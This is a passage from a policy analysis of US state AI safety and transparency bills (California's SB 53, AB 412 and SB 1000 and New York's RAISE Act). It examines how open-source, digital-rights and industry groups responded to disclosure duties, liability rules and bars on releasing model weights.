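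The lists are also inexact, so a group's absence from one proves little about its position. The Senate Rules Committee (2025) checked positions on September 9 and counted 48 supporters and eight opponents. Its list leaves out Anthropic and the Center for Digital Democracy, which are on the Assembly's list, and includes the California Democratic Party, which is not. It omits the trade group Chamber of Progress from the opponents, although the same document quotes the group's letter at length. The Assembly committee printed its list before the September 11 hearing, where people could also state a position in person, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

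### Where the new supporters came from

All 38 organisations that supported SB 53 in July still supported it in September, and 16 more had joined them. About half of the new supporters, including Mothers Against Media Addiction, ParentsTogether Action and the Young People's Alliance, work on children, young people or social media. In a September 24 letter published by Encode (2025), a coalition of groups with similar concerns argued that policymakers had failed to foresee the harm social media would do and should not repeat the mistake with AI. They made this argument without discussing model weights, and they had no obvious stake in the dispute about them.

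Many of the other supporters, such as Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute, study or campaign about the dangers of advanced AI. The University of California, two large labour organisations and a few small technology companies also supported the bill. The number of supporters more than tripled between April and September, mostly because the campaign reached new kinds of organisation, not because the open-source critics of SB 1047 had changed their minds.

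### The critics of SB 1047

Oakland Privacy is the closest example of a critic that changed its position. In June 2024, the Assembly's list for SB 1047 included both it and EFF under "support if amended". It supported SB 53 without conditions in April, July and September 2025.

However, Oakland Privacy first registered its support when the bill contained no disclosure duties, and committees may simply have kept listing it as a supporter. It also did not sign the August 7 letter in which Encode (2025) and 33 other organisations argued for those duties in detail. Oakland Privacy evidently supported whistleblower protection and CalCompute, and it did not withdraw its support when the bill expanded, but it is less certain that it actively wanted the disclosure duties.

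The Center for Digital Democracy, a consumer-privacy group separate from CDT, is better evidence on that question. It and the Public Interest Privacy Center joined the supporters between July and September, when the bill already required disclosure. But neither was a leading critic of SB 1047, so their support shows that some privacy advocates like disclosure rules, not that opponents of release limits came to support such rules.

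The legislature's records list no position on SB 53 from EFF, Mozilla, Hugging Face, EleutherAI or the AI Alliance. EFF and Mozilla do not seem to have published statements on the bill either, though Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the Alliance may have stated their views elsewhere. The Alliance had publicly opposed SB 1047, and in a statement on the possible veto it repeated that the bill would burden open-source development and make start-ups more dependent on proprietary systems.

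These groups' absence in April makes it harder to read their later silence as acceptance of disclosure rules. In 2024 EFF had asked legislators to cut SB 1047 down to CalCompute. The April version of SB 53 came close to this, since it contained CalCompute and whistleblower protection, which EFF's letter had not criticised. EFF still did not register support. Funding may have been one reason, because Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024) had insisted that California fully fund CalCompute, and SB 53 left the funding to a later budget. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had also praised CalCompute, and they were absent too. Whatever kept these groups from supporting a version they had reason to like, such as a shortage of staff or more urgent work, may also explain their silence on the later versions.

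Their silence is still some evidence, because all four had written about SB 1047 and knew how to object. They also had time to do so, since SB 53's disclosure duties were public for two months before the final vote. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had sent their joint letter three weeks before SB 1047 passed.

A group's silence on SB 53 is stronger evidence that it could tolerate the bill if the group usually speaks out against bills it strongly dislikes. Suppose, for illustration, that EFF would publicly oppose 70 percent of the bills it strongly disliked and 5 percent of those it could tolerate. It would then stay silent on about 30 percent of the bills it strongly disliked and 95 percent of those it could tolerate, so its silence would be about three times as likely if it could tolerate SB 53 as if it strongly disliked it. A small research lab might oppose only 20 percent of the bills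 it strongly disliked and the same 5 percent of those it could tolerate. Its silence would be only about 1.2 times as likely if it could tolerate the bill, which is almost no evidence.

In 2024, EFF complained that SB 1047's focus on long-term catastrophes drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. It could have raised this objection to SB 53, which has much the same focus. If EFF still held that view in 2025, it did not consider it reason enough to register opposition to a disclosure bill.

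A group missing from the lists may still have opposed the bill. Neither OpenAI nor Andreessen Horowitz appears on any of them, but both argued publicly against state rules of this kind.

### What the opponents said

CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists OpenAI, the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet as opponents of SB 53 that wanted Congress to set a national policy instead. But OpenAI's letter to Governor Newsom did not name the bill, according to *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*. The letter argued that a company that met federal or European standards should count as complying with state safety rules. SB 53 allows a little of this, because the Office of Emergency Services can designate federal incident-reporting rules as an acceptable substitute if they are at least as strict.

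Andreessen Horowitz suggested in a blog post that some Californian bills might violate the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that stops states from unfairly restricting interstate trade. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* calls the suggestion vague. In 2024 the firm had argued that SB 1047 favoured closed models over open ones. The constitutional argument is about which government should make the rules, and it could apply to a disclosure duty or a ban on release, and to open or closed models.

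The industry had also moved some of its effort from letters to election spending. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman backed a new political fund called Leading the Future, and Meta started a separate one for California. According to Transformer, both funds existed to discourage AI regulation. Such spending could put pressure on legislators without appearing on a committee's list of supporters and opponents.

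Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 outright. In a July letter, it called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and warned that attackers could exploit the weaknesses developers would have to publish. It also objected to a threshold of $100 million in computing costs. The July 8 version of the bill had already replaced that threshold with one of 10^26 operations, so the group may have written part of the letter about an earlier version. The letter did not mention open source.

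In July, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet argued that a developer could not be expected to report incidents involving systems that other people controlled, and they asked legislators to take account of open-source models. They had some reason to worry, because the bill's July text required developers to report any unauthorised modification of a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt. This could have included a stranger altering a published model in breach of its licence. The September text covered such modifications only if they caused death or injury.

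By September the three groups had reduced this complaint to a request for a clarification like the one the Out of Control essay proposed, but covering all of a developer's obligations for models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified. The request is reasonable, and it accepts that developers should disclose information about their own models. Their complaint is the only objection to SB 53 about open source in the letters that the Assembly committee printed.

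The three groups' other September complaints would apply equally to a company that never published any weights:

- Summaries of internal risk every three months were too frequent, and hackers might steal them from the state.
- A penalty of up to $1 million was excessive for what might be a paperwork error.
- Companies should have at least 60 days to correct a violation.
- The whistleblower section rewrote the law for a single industry.

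The California Chamber of Commerce took a position on both bills, so its views on them can be compared more directly. In its *Floor Alert* (2024), it "strongly" opposed SB 1047, called it fundamentally flawed and said no clarification could fix it. In 2025 it opposed SB 53 unless amended, but thanked Wiener for several changes and welcomed the move towards transparency. This is good evidence that one large business group found SB 53 easier to accept, though a community lab could have different reasons for its view.

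### Other explanations for the quieter reception

For community labs, one plausible explanation is that small developers could be more confident of staying exempt from the heavier duties under SB 53 than under SB 1047. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) expressed concern that officials would not keep that bill's thresholds up to date. The July version of SB 53 let the Attorney General redefine a "large developer", but not to include developers with fewer resources. In the final version, only the legislature can change the definitions.

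Legislators had also learned from the earlier dispute. For instance, the July proposal on disclosing shutdown abilities applied only to models the developer still controlled.

The governor's working group probably restrained the business lobby. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the group's report may have given Wiener the go-ahead to add disclosure. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies based many of their objections on SB 53's departures from the report, which made it awkward for them to reject disclosure altogether, since the report had recommended it. Encode told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments. Lobbyists who expected Newsom to sign the bill had more reason to bargain over details than to try to defeat it. This explanation works less well for EFF, which had objected to SB 1047 despite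 having no products to protect.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 too late to explain much about the positions groups took over the summer. It was not among the supporters in July, and the Senate's list of September 9 still omitted it. In its letter to the Assembly, Anthropic argued that the bill would formalise what it and other leading labs already did, which made it harder for those labs to call the bill a heavy burden. But Anthropic's support would hardly have reassured people who suspect closed labs of using regulation against open competitors.

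Federal politics may have mattered more to companies. Congress had recently rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, as Encode pointed out in July, but opponents could still hope that a national law would override SB 53. IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* notes that industry resistance and federal discouragement had hindered broader state laws. Some companies may have tolerated a disclosure law because they preferred it to whatever California might try next. Digital-rights groups may also have been busy in Washington, but this is a guess.

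SB 53 may have met less opposition because it left out so much else, and this explanation is the hardest to separate from acceptance of disclosure. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* suggests that the bill was more popular because it was less severe than SB 1047, which it says would have made companies liable for any harm their models caused. That is an exaggeration, since the final text of SB 1047 required only reasonable care. But SB 53 did drop the earlier bill's bar on release, duty to guard against what others might do with a model, customer checks and state board.

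Legislators removed all of these provisions at once, so we can't tell from the reaction which one mattered most. EFF might have objected again if SB 53 had kept the customer checks, and EleutherAI might have objected to a duty covering modified models. The comparison supports only the claim that SB 1047 as a whole bothered these groups more than SB 53 did. A bill that combined disclosure with just one of the provisions SB 53 left out would be a better test of disclosure.

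## Why did New York's RAISE Act draw opposition in the name of open source?

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a bill on frontier models sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025, a month before Senator Wiener added disclosure duties to SB 53. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) describes it as "primarily a transparency bill". The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, predicted that it would result in a "de facto ban on the release of large open source models" in New York.

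Both descriptions have some basis in the bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). Its main section was headed "Transparency requirements" and required large developers to publish a safety plan. But the same section also required them to put "appropriate safeguards" in place before deploying a model, and barred them from deploying it if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban is a capability restriction much like the one in SB 1047.

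### The bill as passed in June 2025

The RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for such models. A frontier model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. A smaller model also counted if a developer had spent more than $5 million training it to imitate a frontier model (knowledge distillation). MultiState expected the law to cover essentially OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta.

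"Critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that committed a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention.

The safety plan had to describe the developer's protections and its tests, including tests of whether someone could misuse or modify the model in ways that increased the risk. Developers had to publish a redacted copy, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The Attorney General could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, or ask a court for an order against the developer.

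### The AI Alliance's letter

The AI Alliance (2025) wrote to the leaders of both houses on June 10, two days before the bill passed. It objected first that developers would have to assess and reduce risks from "an indefinite range of downstream uses". This is partly right, because a developer did have to consider what others might do with its model, including after modifying it. But it had to consider only uses that could lead to critical harm, so it could ignore fraud, harassment and most other misuse.

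The Alliance's claim that the bill "imposes liability on model developers for downstream harms" is also partly right. The bill gave victims no new right to sue and let developers argue that someone else was responsible. In the Assembly debate, Bores said the common law already dealt with liability after the fact and the bill was about planning for extreme cases. But a developer could be fined for releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk, and for an open-weight model, much of that risk comes from what other people do with it.

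The bill did limit the developer's responsibility for those people. A harm inflicted by someone else counted only if three conditions were met:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm.
- The other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
- A different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

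The Alliance called such concepts "untested". Courts have long used foreseeability and substantial causation in negligence cases, but they have little experience applying them to published weights. Suppose a million people download a model and one of them uses it to make a biological weapon. The developer could argue that an attack by any particular user was improbable. The Attorney General could answer that an attack by somebody was likely, and that keeping the weights private would have prevented it. If a court accepted the Attorney General's argument, the third condition would offer open developers little protection. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society said that much would depend on how the Attorney General interpreted "reasonable".

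Whether the bill amounted to a ban depends on the model. A developer could publish the weights of a model that gives little help to someone building a weapon, even with its safeguards removed. If a model would give expert help once its refusals were removed, an open developer would probably have to keep the weights private, while a closed company might still deploy it behind filters and account checks. So the bill would have barred the release of dangerous open models rather than all large ones, and as models improved, it would have restricted open developers before closed ones.

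The sponsors made the ban on releasing risky models sound milder than it was. Bores told TechSpective (*Prudent Guardrails for the AI Race*, 2025) that "if their testing shows an unreasonable risk, they can't release that model." But the ban did not depend on the developer's tests, so a company whose tests found nothing could still have broken the law if the risk was in fact unreasonable. This somewhat worsened the uncertainty the Alliance complained about.

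The Alliance's warning about start-ups is weaker. It feared that young companies would face obligations "because they build AI derived from frontier models", which probably refers to the rule on distillation. But the duties fell only on large developers. If a start-up spent $6 million distilling a frontier model, the result would also have counted as a frontier model, but the start-up would have been well below the $100 million spending threshold for large developers. The Alliance argued more convincingly that start-ups could lose access to models that Meta or others chose not to publish.

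It also predicted that providers of open models would forbid New York companies to use them. Such a licence term might not have helped the providers much, because the bill covered any model "developed, deployed, or operating" even partly in the state. The bill would have covered a company with a laboratory in Manhattan wherever its users lived.

The AI Alliance also objected to the transparency rules themselves. It called the safety plan "layers of busy work" that would do little for security, and its summary criticised the bill's "vague and overly broad risk and transparency requirements". This counts against the idea that open-source groups object only to limits on release. However, the letter gives this complaint much less weight than the threat to open models, and ties it to vague standards, which better drafting could improve. In the Assembly, Bores answered the general charge of red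 tape by citing an opponent's memo, which estimated that the work would take one full-time employee.

The letter doesn't mention the 72-hour incident reports, even though they would have been awkward for open developers. Reportable incidents included malicious use of a model's weights and a critical failure of "controls limiting the ability to modify a frontier model", if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Most open-weight models stripped of their safeguards are too weak for this rule to matter, but the developer of a stronger one might have had to decide within three days whether a stranger's upload of a stripped version was an incident.

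### The trade associations

A week earlier, CCIA (2025) had argued almost entirely on open-source grounds. It said developers should not be liable for what others do to their models, just as the mechanic, not the engine's maker, is liable if a car engine explodes after the mechanic modifies it. It also objected to a clause voiding contracts that shift liability to users. Open-source licences have contained such terms since at least the first GNU General Public License, the standard licence for much free software, and CCIA argued that developers could not function without them.

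The original bill, New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), contained the clause. CCIA exaggerated its effect, because the clause voided only waivers of liability "arising from a violation of this article". An open-source licence could still have disclaimed responsibility for ordinary bugs. But the objection was sound for catastrophic harm, and the version that passed does not include the clause.

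The March bill was also harsher on developers for what third parties did. It counted a harm if the developer had made it "substantially easier or more likely" that someone would inflict it, a test that nearly any useful model could fail. The three conditions that replaced this test address much of CCIA's complaint about unforeseeable uses. The Alliance evidently wrote its letter with the newer test in mind, since the letter mentions whether developers could "reasonably foresee and prevent" harmful uses, but it still opposed the bill.

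R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025) is a joint letter sent in May by nine signatories, including CCIA, NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and TechFreedom. They objected to annual audits and to fines based on computing costs, both of which legislators later removed. They also warned that the bill might require approval before release, though neither version did. The letter does not mention open source, and its complaint about misuse by third parties applies as much to a company that sells access to a chatbot as to an open-source developer.

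NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, asked for a veto after the bill passed. Hedger (2025), in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, argued that making companies describe how they would reduce critical harm was compelled speech. He cited a case in which a federal appeals court had objected to a California law that made businesses give opinions about the harms of their own websites. This objection is to disclosure itself, so removing the bar on release would not answer it. Like the joint letter, the veto request does not mention open source.

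In August the sponsors replied that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had accepted the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI. Gounardes (2025), in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, took this as proof that companies could also comply with RAISE. This is a good answer to the charge that safety plans are unworkable, but a weaker one to objections about the bar on release, since the three companies named mostly sell access to models on their own servers.

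### Whom did the Alliance speak for?

The Alliance said in the letter that it represented "the open source AI community", including model providers, academics and non-profits. Only its advocacy arm, the AI Alliance Association, signed the letter, which lists no members. The association's founding co-chairs came from IBM and Meta.

The bill would have affected the Alliance's members very differently. Meta would almost certainly have counted as a large developer, required to write a safety plan and exposed to fines. Hugging Face would have had no duties just for hosting other people's models, but it would have been worse off if Meta stopped publishing its models. The letter's arguments about liability and compliance therefore match Meta's direct interests, while those about access match the interests of both companies. We don't know who drafted or approved the letter, so we can't say how much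 the smaller members agreed with it.

EFF, Mozilla and Hugging Face do not seem to have published positions of their own on RAISE, although all three had written about SB 1047. New York's lobbying records don't show which side a group took, so they can't reveal these groups' positions either. That leaves the Alliance as the main group opposing the bill on behalf of open source, while CCIA made a similar case on behalf of technology companies.

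Nathan Labenz, who is sympathetic to open models and says he has long argued against heavy-handed technology regulation, came to a different conclusion when he interviewed Bores about the March version for The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*. He found Bores's defence of the bill's neutral stance on open source "quite compelling" and hoped it would push supporters of open models to invest in better safety techniques. The bill held open and closed models to the same standard, though open developers would have found it harder to meet.

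### The campaign against RAISE

Most of the public campaign was about start-ups and competition with China. According to Transformer, the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 to lobby in New York in 2025. It also spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other state bills. Its Google advertisements about RAISE appeared more than six million times. Some of its Facebook advertisements gave viewers a form letter to send to the governor, so letters from citizens would have been poor evidence of what open-source developers thought.

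Bores said he sent drafts to the leading AI companies before introducing the bill, and that some engaged seriously. He complained that Californian venture capital groups declined to suggest changes and then paid to defeat it. The bill's supporters included labour groups, some start-ups and investors, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Transformer cited a poll in which 84 percent of New Yorkers backed the bill.

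In November 2025 the leaders of Leading the Future, the political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, said they would spend millions to defeat Bores, who was running for Congress. They called RAISE an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China, as Newsio's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act* (2025) reports. By February the fund had raised more than $125 million and spent $1 million on an advertisement about Bores's work at Palantir, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026).

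### The rewrite

After a bill passes in New York, the governor can sign it in exchange for legislators' agreement to change it through a second bill, called a chapter amendment. MultiState estimates that Governor Hochul has done this with about one bill in seven. She signed RAISE on December 19, 2025, on condition that legislators rewrite it. In her memo, she said the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This resembles one of the Alliance's complaints, although the quoted passage does not mention open source.

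Hochul signed the replacement on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the earlier text entirely and takes most of its definitions and duties from SB 53. The table shows how the terms changed.

| Provision | March 2025 bill | Passed June 2025 | In force January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing | Over $100 million spent on computing | 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue |
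| Bar on risky deployment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Duty to add safeguards | Yes | Yes | Only those in the developer's own framework |
| Contracts that waive liability | Void | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, for fewer kinds of incident |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of computing costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

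The move to fixed penalties in June lowered the maximum for companies with computing costs above $200 million. A company that had spent $1 billion would have faced up to $50 million for a first violation under the March bill and up to $10 million under the June one.

The revenue threshold matters to open developers because they often earn little from the models they give away. The June bill would have imposed all its duties on a lab that had spent $150 million on training and earned nothing. Under the final law, the same lab would have only the light duties that SB 53 places on smaller frontier developers, and the penalty clause would not apply to it.

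New York's RAISE Act differs from California's SB 53 in several ways. It requires a large developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while SB 53 requires a description of how the developer approaches it. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, and it can add reporting or publication requirements without going back to the legislature.

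The most unusual addition is that no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the office and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement covers things like names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the law gives the office no power to refuse a filing because a model is dangerous, so the requirement is only a little like licensing. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day on top of what it owes.

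A hospital running downloaded weights almost certainly doesn't need to file under this part of the law, because the filing requirement applies only to large frontier developers. But one sentence might still worry people who use open models, because it penalises "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without the required filing, and the law never defines "large frontier model".

### Incidents involving modified models

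Under Hochul's agreement with the legislature, a developer's incident report about a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could "describe limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge", according to her memo. The memo appears in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

The law that legislators then passed omits that sentence. Like SB 53, the final text requires reports about incidents "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models and doesn't specify whether a stranger's modified copy still counts. The words "if any" in Hochul's memo don't settle this either.

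The omission probably makes little practical difference. The report needs only the same few facts as in California, and a developer can say that it knows no more and file an amended report later. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has, so it does not have to watch every copy of its model. Still, the memo's sentence would have reassured open developers with almost no downside, and CCIA and its allies had asked California for a similar clarification a few months earlier.

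### Objections after the rewrite

The AI Alliance does not seem to have published a new objection to the final law. The provisions it had mainly opposed were gone, but two others it had complained about remained: the law still uses a compute threshold, which the Alliance had called a bad proxy for risk, and still requires companies to write safety documents. If those had been its main concern, the Alliance would have had reason to keep objecting, though it may have decided not to fight a law the governor had already signed.

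Opposition on other grounds continued, and Leading the Future was still attacking Bores in February 2026. President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine thought the government might argue that RAISE's disclosure rules are compelled speech, as NetChoice had already done. These arguments concern federal power and free speech and apply equally to open and closed models.

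Meanwhile, the state is preparing to enforce the law. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and large developers can already register.

### RAISE and SB 53

Comparing RAISE with SB 53 comes close to providing the test that SB 1047 could not. In the summer of 2025, both bills required safety plans and incident reports from the largest developers, but only RAISE also barred risky releases. The AI Alliance wrote against RAISE in June. It appears on none of the Californian lists for SB 53, even though that bill gained its disclosure requirements four weeks later and would also have covered Meta. The simplest explanation is that the Alliance cared most about being able to release models.

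Other explanations are possible. The Alliance had only just incorporated its advocacy arm and may have lacked the staff for two campaigns. RAISE also had larger fines and vaguer standards than SB 53. CCIA opposed or criticised both bills, but its case against the New York bill was entirely about open source, while in California its complaint about open source shrank to a request for one clarification.

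The dispute could easily return. In September 2026 Hochul said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The new office probably could not impose one by itself, since its express power to add requirements covers reporting and publication, and the law contains no shutdown duty for it to implement. If legislators required a kill switch, they would have to decide whether it covered copies that other people had downloaded, as California's legislators did with SB 1047.

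## Which transparency laws do open-source and digital-rights groups oppose?

EFF, Mozilla and Hugging Face registered no position on SB 53, but in 2026 each objected to another California bill on AI disclosure. EFF opposed AB 412, which would have helped artists find out whether a developer had trained a model on their work. Mozilla, Hugging Face and two other companies asked for changes to SB 1000, a bill about marking AI-generated images, video and audio. Neither bill dealt with catastrophic risk.

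### AB 412 and copyrighted training data

AB 412, which Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025, would have let an illustrator ask whether a model's training data included her copyrighted drawings. An existing California law, AB 2013, makes developers publish a high-level summary of their datasets. That summary might show that the data included copyrighted drawings, but not whether hers were among them.

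The bill changed a good deal along the way. As the digests in CalMatters' *AB 412* (2026) show, it originally required developers to document every copyrighted work they had used in training, along with its owner. Legislators then limited this to works the developer knew it had used, and added a system in which owners sent digital "fingerprints" of their works for comparison. Amendments in June 2026 removed both the documentation duty and the fingerprints. The last version, the California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026), set out this process:

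1. A copyright owner goes to the developer's website, proves their identity and gives the registration numbers of one or more works.
2. The developer searches its training data and other relevant records for copies, including cropped, resized or excerpted ones.
3. Within 30 days, the developer sends the owner a list of the works it found.
4. If the developer doesn't answer properly, the owner can give notice and then sue, unless the developer fixes the problem within another 30 days.

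The owner could claim $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher, and each day after the first 30 counted as a separate violation. A developer that ignored one request for 100 days past the deadline could owe $100,000, plus the owner's legal fees.

AB 412 had no minimum for revenue, users or computation. It covered anyone who made or substantially modified a generative model and either used it commercially in California or released it for foreseeable commercial use. Many open-weight models are licensed for commercial use, so the bill could have covered a hobbyist who fine-tuned one and published the result.

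### Cost and feasibility

In 2025 EFF warned that a two-person start-up building an open-source chatbot would face the same burdens as Google or Meta. It argued that large companies could hire lawyers and compliance staff, while small developers would close, sell out or never start. EFF also complained that the exemption for non-commercial research covered only universities and governments, which left out hobbyists and independent researchers.

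In *A.B. 412* (2026), a letter sent to a Senate committee on June 1, EFF argues that the bill "demands the impossible". The US Copyright Office offers no way to search its registrations in bulk. Owners can register photographs or newspaper articles in groups, with little detail about each item, and can register a work after a developer has searched for it. A single website may hold millions of posts and pictures with no reliable information about who owns them.

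These are good reasons not to make developers identify every registered work without help. But the version EFF criticised required them to document only the works they knew they had used, so EFF overstated the duty in its letter. The June amendments removed that duty and left owners to supply the registration numbers, which resolves much of the complaint.

Searching would still have been difficult. A developer would have had to look for "substantially similar" copies, which is expensive in a collection of billions of images. It could not have required the owner to send a copy good enough to train on, but it could have asked for other information it reasonably needed, perhaps a small or low-quality version of a drawing. The cost of building a search tool would have burdened small developers most.

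The last version of the bill would have burdened people who fine-tune other developers' models less than EFF suggested, because it required developers to search only the records they kept. Someone who adapted Llama for disabled users could have searched their own few thousand examples without having to find out what data Meta had used.

The bill also exempted models trained entirely on datasets that anyone could obtain for free. This would not help most developers of open-weight models, who publish the weights but not the data. EFF said in 2025 that the exemption had no practical value because nearly every AI system relies on mixed sources. A lab that published its whole dataset to qualify might also infringe copyright if the dataset contained other people's books.

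### Lists and lawsuits

EFF called AB 412 a government-mandated "reading list" for lawsuits. A copyright owner could sue in state court over a missing answer, or use a complete answer as evidence in a federal copyright case. EFF believes that training is very likely fair use, the doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission, and it wants federal courts to settle the question. In its June letter, EFF cited more than 100 copyright lawsuits against AI companies as proof that owners can already defend themselves.

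Supporters of AB 412 wanted copyright owners to be able to enforce their rights. Bauer-Kahan told a hearing transcribed by CalMatters that the bill set no rules on whether or how developers could train models, and only let owners find out whether their own works had been used. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026), the staff analysis for a June 23 hearing, says that an owner can otherwise learn whether a developer used a particular work only by suing, which many artists cannot afford. The Concept Art Association, one of the bill's three sponsors, said that developers could reassure owners whose work they had not used and negotiate deals with the others.

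The supporters have the stronger argument about access to courts. A hundred lawsuits show that publishers and large groups of authors can sue, but not that a single illustrator can. The lists can also matter even when training is fair use, because a company may have obtained its copies illegally. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge held that training on books was fair use but that downloading pirated copies was not, and Anthropic agreed to set up a $1.5 billion fund for authors.

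The same case shows why EFF worries about small developers. The settlement was expected to pay each author about $3,000. At that rate, a lab that had used pirated books by 10,000 authors would owe $30 million. But it would owe the money for copying the books illegally, which AB 412 would only have revealed. People's views of copyright law will mostly determine whether they think that is a good outcome.

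EFF and other opponents also argued that federal copyright law overrides AB 412. The committee's staff thought the bill probably did not create a right that competes with copyright, since it neither forbade training nor required payment for it. They were less sure whether a court would find that it obstructed federal law in some other way.

EFF (2025) calls transparency in AI development "a laudable goal" and asks for laws that do not help owners "weaponize copyright claims". So it does not reject disclosure in general, but it proposes no alternative for artists who want to know about their own work.

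### What happened to AB 412

The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, but it stalled until the following year. In June 2026 two Senate committees approved it, the second by 12 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *Generative artificial intelligence*. The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill on August 13, which ended its chances for the session. The legislative record doesn't include a reason, so it is unclear how much EFF's opposition mattered.

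The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed mostly business groups as opponents, but also EFF, the digital-rights group Public Knowledge, Library Futures, and Creative Commons, which writes licences for sharing creative work. EFF was still on the list after the June 11 amendments, but its letter was about the earlier text, and the committee may have carried its position forward. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI are not on the list.

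EFF campaigned against AB 412 in 2025, while the California legislature was also considering SB 53. It evidently had the staff to follow Californian AI bills and was willing to oppose one presented as a transparency measure. This makes its silence on SB 53 somewhat better evidence that it could tolerate that bill. However, copyright is one of EFF's main subjects, so it may have made time for AB 412 that it wouldn't have made for a bill about catastrophic risk.

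### The AI Transparency Act

The California AI Transparency Act (SB 942), which Senator Josh Becker wrote in 2024, took effect on August 2, 2026. It covered generative systems with more than a million monthly users worldwide (Cooley, *California's New AI Laws Focus on Training Data, Content Transparency*, 2024). Providers had to put a hidden, machine-readable mark in every image, video or audio clip their systems made, recording which system made it and when. They also had to offer a free tool for detecting content from their systems.

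To keep people from switching off the marks, SB 942 required providers to make their licensees keep the marking function, and to revoke the licence of anyone they knew had removed it. Becker's SB 1000 proposed to revise this clause and delete the million-user threshold. Under the June 9 version, every licence would have to require compliance as far as technically feasible and let the provider end the licence after a violation. A provider that learned of a violation by an identifiable licensee would have 72 hours to end the licence, and the licensee would then have to stop using the system and any copies. Providers would not have to monitor their licensees.

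The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of SB 1000 for a June 16 hearing, lists no opposition to the bill. TechNet, a trade group that had opposed SB 53 unless amended, supported SB 1000 if amended but complained that the bill made developers police their customers.

A week later GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, announced that it had joined Hugging Face, Mozilla Corporation and Black Forest Labs in asking legislators to change the bill rather than reject it. Mozilla Corporation is the commercial arm of the non-profit Mozilla, and Black Forest Labs makes image generators. GitHub described the problem as narrow and said the group's amendments would preserve the bill's transparency goals.

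### Can a developer end an open-source licence?

GitHub argued that open-source licences are meant to be permanent, so that people can build on code without fear that its owner will withdraw permission, and that a duty to revoke them would make open-source projects unreliable. It also thought the duty was unnecessary because the law already covered developers who modified and deployed a system. It preferred the European Union's approach, which only requires developers of open models to explain good practice to downstream users in their documentation.

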